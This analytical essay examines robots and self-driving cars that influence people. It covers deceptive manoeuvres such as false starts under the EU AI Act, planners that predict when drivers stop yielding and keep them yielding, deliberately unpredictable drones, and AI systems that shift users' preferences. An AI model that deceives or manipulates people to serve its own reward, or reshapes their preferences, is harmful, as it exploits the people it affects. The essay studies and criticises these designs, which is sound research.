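The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, published in February 2025, discuss the technique, the distortion of behaviour and the harm separately. The ban applies only if a system meets all the conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, but it doesn't require anyone to have intended manipulation. So a planner would not escape the ban just because it found the false start by searching for low-cost movements. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025) reports that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines help people interpret the Act, but they aren't binding, as Pingen notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

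The Act leaves much of vehicle safety to other laws, so the ban may not apply to driverless cars. Even if it did, most of a robot's movements could not meet its test. An honest merge uses no deceptive technique, so it would fall outside the ban even if it caused a crash, and road-safety law would have to deal with it. The slow-down might count as manipulative because it hides its purpose, but sending a driver into a faster lane rarely does her significant harm.

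The false start is the most likely of the four to qualify. It deceives the driver into dropping back when she would otherwise have kept her speed. A single false start on a quiet road probably wouldn't meet the harm condition. But if a fleet of cars regularly made false starts in fast, dense traffic, a driver would be reasonably likely to brake too hard and cause a collision, and an injury to the driver behind would count. The plea could also meet the harm condition if the robot kept using it where people had to step into the road to get out of its way.

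The condition about harm also means that the ban permits some influence that people can't resist. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, including ones that use subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices such as giving up smoking. A household robot could probably use such techniques on its owner without breaking the ban, even if he couldn't notice them and had never said he wanted to quit smoking.

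## What changes when people meet the same robots again and again?

A driver may brake the first time a robot car cuts in front of her. If this happens every morning, she may learn to speed up and close the gap as soon as she sees a robot car drifting towards her lane. A model of her behaviour based on the first morning will then wrongly predict that she will brake, which could cause a crash.

Sagheb and colleagues observed this kind of change. Forty-five people took part online, and ten used a driving simulator. Each met the same automated car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The car used a leader-follower planner designed to slow the person down and avoid a crash. By the last meeting, the online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often than at first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The simulator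 drivers also got further along the road in all three settings. They had practised without the robot car until they drove expertly, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the change.

People adapt in different ways. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants described the automated cars as more aggressive than the human-driven ones. About half of those who noticed a difference sped up or overtook, and the rest kept their distance. One became more cautious when a car seemed more reckless, and a planner that learned from such drivers would learn that reckless driving works to its advantage. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, also found that drivers in a simulator responded significantly differently to cars that yielded, cars that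 didn't, and cars that adjusted to them.

### Planning for a person who adapts

Sagheb and colleagues propose a planner that expects people to change. It models the person with three equations:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

Here $s$ is what the robot can observe, such as the positions of both cars, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. $z$ is the person's current strategy, for example driving defensively, and $\phi$ is the set of rules by which she changes strategy, for example "slow down if the car merges". The robot's actions affect $s$, $z$ and $\phi$. The robot can't observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it estimates them from what she does and plans for how its actions now will affect her later responses. Earlier planners are special cases in which $\phi$ never changes.

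In one of their simulations, the driver stopped giving way once the car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six meetings. A planner that predicted this could merge at every second meeting, and she would keep giving way. Using the figures from our small-gap merge, the robot would lose 390 over 60 meetings, compared with 480 if it always waited, and she would lose 120. A car that merged every time would make her brake four times before she closed the gap at the fifth. Even if that led to a near-collision, at a loss of 60, and the car always waited afterwards, she would lose only 76 in total. A planner that predicts when she will stop giving way can therefore leave her worse off than one that merges until she does.

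### Two studies of lasting influence

Sagheb and colleagues tested simplified or approximate versions of this planner on real people. In the first study, 11 participants walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met two versions of the drone 25 times. The leader-follower version backed off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The other version's reward included a bonus for keeping the person uncertain about the drone's objective. In practice, it switched at random between backing off early and late.

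The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing, which Sagheb and colleagues interpret as people giving way to it more. But part of the difference may come from the drone's own rule for when to reverse. The predictable drone reversed for longer in its last eight meetings than in its first eight, as one would expect if people were learning not to give way, but this difference was not statistically significant.

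In the second study, 20 people drove in a simulator alongside three versions of an automated car. One used the leader-follower planner, another added random noise to that planner's movements, and the third planned for how the driver would adapt over time. Each participant met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The third car held people back more than the others in both settings. It had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

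Participants rated how predictable each car was and how much they had changed their own driving because of it. They found the third car the hardest to predict and said they had adjusted to it the most. These were the only survey questions, so we don't know whether participants thought the car was fair, felt comfortable near it or objected to what it did. They had some reason to object, because they scored points for making progress while the car's reward rose as they slowed down.

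In both studies, the most influential robot was also harder to predict. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) examines how easily people can infer a robot's strategy over repeated meetings. In its experiment, a driver and an automated car meet at a junction where both face yield signs, so the driver has to learn whether the car tends to stop. If both mainly want to avoid a standoff, the car benefits from being predictable. A car that needs to stay unpredictable is probably getting the driver to do something she would avoid if she understood its strategy.

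### Does getting used to a robot mean accepting it?

Sagheb and colleagues warn that robots will harm people if nobody regulates their influence, and they offer their framework as a way to regulate it. But the same framework lets a robot go on influencing people who would otherwise have learned to avoid it. Whether it limits a robot's influence or prolongs it depends on the robot's reward. The car in the driving study was not penalised for making drivers more aggressive over time. An engineer could add that penalty, and the reward would then favour merging less often.

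Lasting influence can be good. One of the paper's examples is a car that keeps an aggressive driver to a safe speed. If he learns to get round it, other people are in danger again. This argument justifies lasting influence only when the robot holds someone to a limit he should respect anyway, not when a car is trying to open a gap in traffic for its own passenger.

A driver who brakes to avoid a collision isn't consenting to the merge, even if she has done it a hundred times, though a company might also argue that by then she has accepted it. She may keep braking because she has given up or no longer notices. The participants in the first driving study yielded at first but passed the car once they had learned how, so their early yielding was hardly acceptance.

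A driver's resistance also protects her. Once she starts closing the gap, merging becomes harder for the car, so even a planner that gives her interests no weight has a reason to stop cutting in. She loses this protection if the planner can keep her from resisting.

Resistance is a poor safeguard, though, because closing a gap at speed is dangerous and protects timid drivers less than bold ones. It would be better if drivers didn't need to resist. A regulator could test cars over months instead of single encounters and use the results to limit their influence. Without something like this, a car that prevents drivers from resisting leaves them with less protection than an ordinary selfish car does.

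### When people exploit the robot

Repeated meetings can also teach people to take advantage of robots. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which a person and a self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car nearer the bridge has right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned more the faster they crossed. For 18 participants, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. Sixteen of them forced it to give up its turn at least once, and all sixteen did so again. One wrote that because the car was "completely submissive", they did whatever suited them.

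Another 37 people met a car that retaliated when someone took its turn. It honked, and in the next round it crossed so slowly that the person could earn at most 2 cents instead of 13. Of the 31 people who bullied this car at least once, 17 did so again. Cooper and colleagues also calculated that a selfish leader's best strategy in this game was to go first every time, whoever had right of way, so a car with an ordinary leader-follower planner would have bullied people.

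The game put nobody in danger and paid people to hurry, so we can't infer from it how common bullying would be on real roads. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used real traffic recorded by Waymo's cars to compare 706 times a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 times one cut in front of another human driver.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
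|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will make room. Or, as Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest, they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably, which makes a shorter gap in front of it less risky. The lower share of very short gaps fits the second explanation better. Speed may also matter, because a driver who is pulling away needs less room, and those who cut in front of a Waymo usually had a larger speed advantage. The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared cases where the car behind was travelling at similar speeds, but that comparison doesn't control for the speed advantage. The recordings also don't show whether these drivers had met a Waymo before.

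Still, the evidence supports some assertiveness. If a car gives up its turn whenever somebody pushes ahead, people will learn to push ahead, and its passengers and everyone waiting behind them will lose time. The drivers who pushed ahead didn't seem to think they were entitled to the bridge. Only 32 per cent of people who met the submissive car called their own driving fair, compared with 73 per cent of those who met the retaliating one.

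But this argument only supports keeping one's own turn, so it doesn't justify the small-gap merge, which takes someone else's. It doesn't clearly justify retaliation either. In the game, the car punished the person who had bullied it. On a real road, it would have to recognise her the next day or punish whoever came next, and blocking a bridge for 18 seconds would also delay everyone behind her. Cooper and colleagues didn't test a milder alternative, such as a car that stopped on the bridge and didn't reverse. That might have removed the advantage of bullying without punishing anyone afterwards.

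### By which preferences should we judge the result?

After enough encounters, people may change what they want as well as how they drive. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should then try to satisfy. They compare eight answers and find a problem with each.

Suppose a fleet of robot cars can slow a hurried commuter down every day or leave her alone. While she is hurried, she rates each slow day at −2. After 20 slow days she becomes calm and rates each further slow day at +1. She rates being left alone at 0 whether she is hurried or calm, and she stays hurried if the cars leave her alone. The table shows what the fleet should do over 100 days under each of the eight standards.

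| Preferences that count | What the cars should do | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has on each day | Slow her down (total +40) | The cars may make her miserable for a while so that she becomes easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Slow her down (+100) | Her early distress counts for nothing once she approves |
| Those she had at the start | Leave her alone | She is held to an outlook she might be glad to lose |
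| Those she would have had without the cars | Leave her alone | The cars can't help her become calmer than she would have been anyway |
| Those she has on each day, but the cars mustn't change them | Leave her alone | The cars may be able to do almost nothing |
| Today's, ignoring all later days | Leave her alone | Benefits and harms that build up slowly don't count |
| Whichever set somebody decides is right | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which preferences should govern her life |
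| All of them, so that none may prefer inaction | Leave her alone | Her hurried self can veto a change she would later welcome |

If the cars count each day's preferences, how far ahead they plan also matters. Slowing her down benefits them only after day 60, so only a planner that looks further ahead than that has a reason to start. Shorter planning isn't a general solution, however. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A system that plans only for the next click will choose it because it wins clicks immediately, even though it later loses a website its readers' trust.

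We also can't tell from the numbers whether the change was good for her. The commuter may have become calm because she discovered that rushing gained her little, or because the cars wore her down until she stopped expecting to get anywhere on time. Her ratings could be the same in both cases, but most people would welcome the first change and object to the second. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story can change our judgement while the mathematics stays the same.

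The most cautious standard, the last in the table, also needs a baseline of inaction. Carroll and colleagues admit this can be hard to define, as it was for courteous cars. They doubt any single standard will work everywhere. But they point out that people often help each other acceptably without settling the question, and they hope AI systems can too.

### Robots that get to know one person

Repetition weakened the car's influence in the first driving study, where people had a reason to resist, but it may strengthen the influence of a robot that somebody relies on. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) analyse robots that build a model of one user and adapt to it. They cite a study in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions, and the case of an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal.

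A robot that someone uses repeatedly can reduce his independence without pressuring him. Suppose a rehabilitation robot detects that a patient enjoys easy exercises and stops suggesting hard ones. He gets less practice, does worse at the hard exercises and avoids them, which seems to confirm the robot's model of his preferences. Andriella and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of success can miss this, because a comfortable, compliant patient looks satisfied. They recommend also measuring whether people keep their skills and their confidence in making decisions. If the patient has come to depend on the robot, taking it away may harm him too.

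On one view, influence is acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves the user room for informed refusal. A patient who has asked for help to walk again might accept a lot of encouragement on these terms. A delivery robot serves no such goal for the residents it passes every day. If it recognised them, it could learn which ones step aside when it shows a sad face, and show it only to them. A robot that kept no record of individual pedestrians couldn't single them out, though it could still learn what works on most people.
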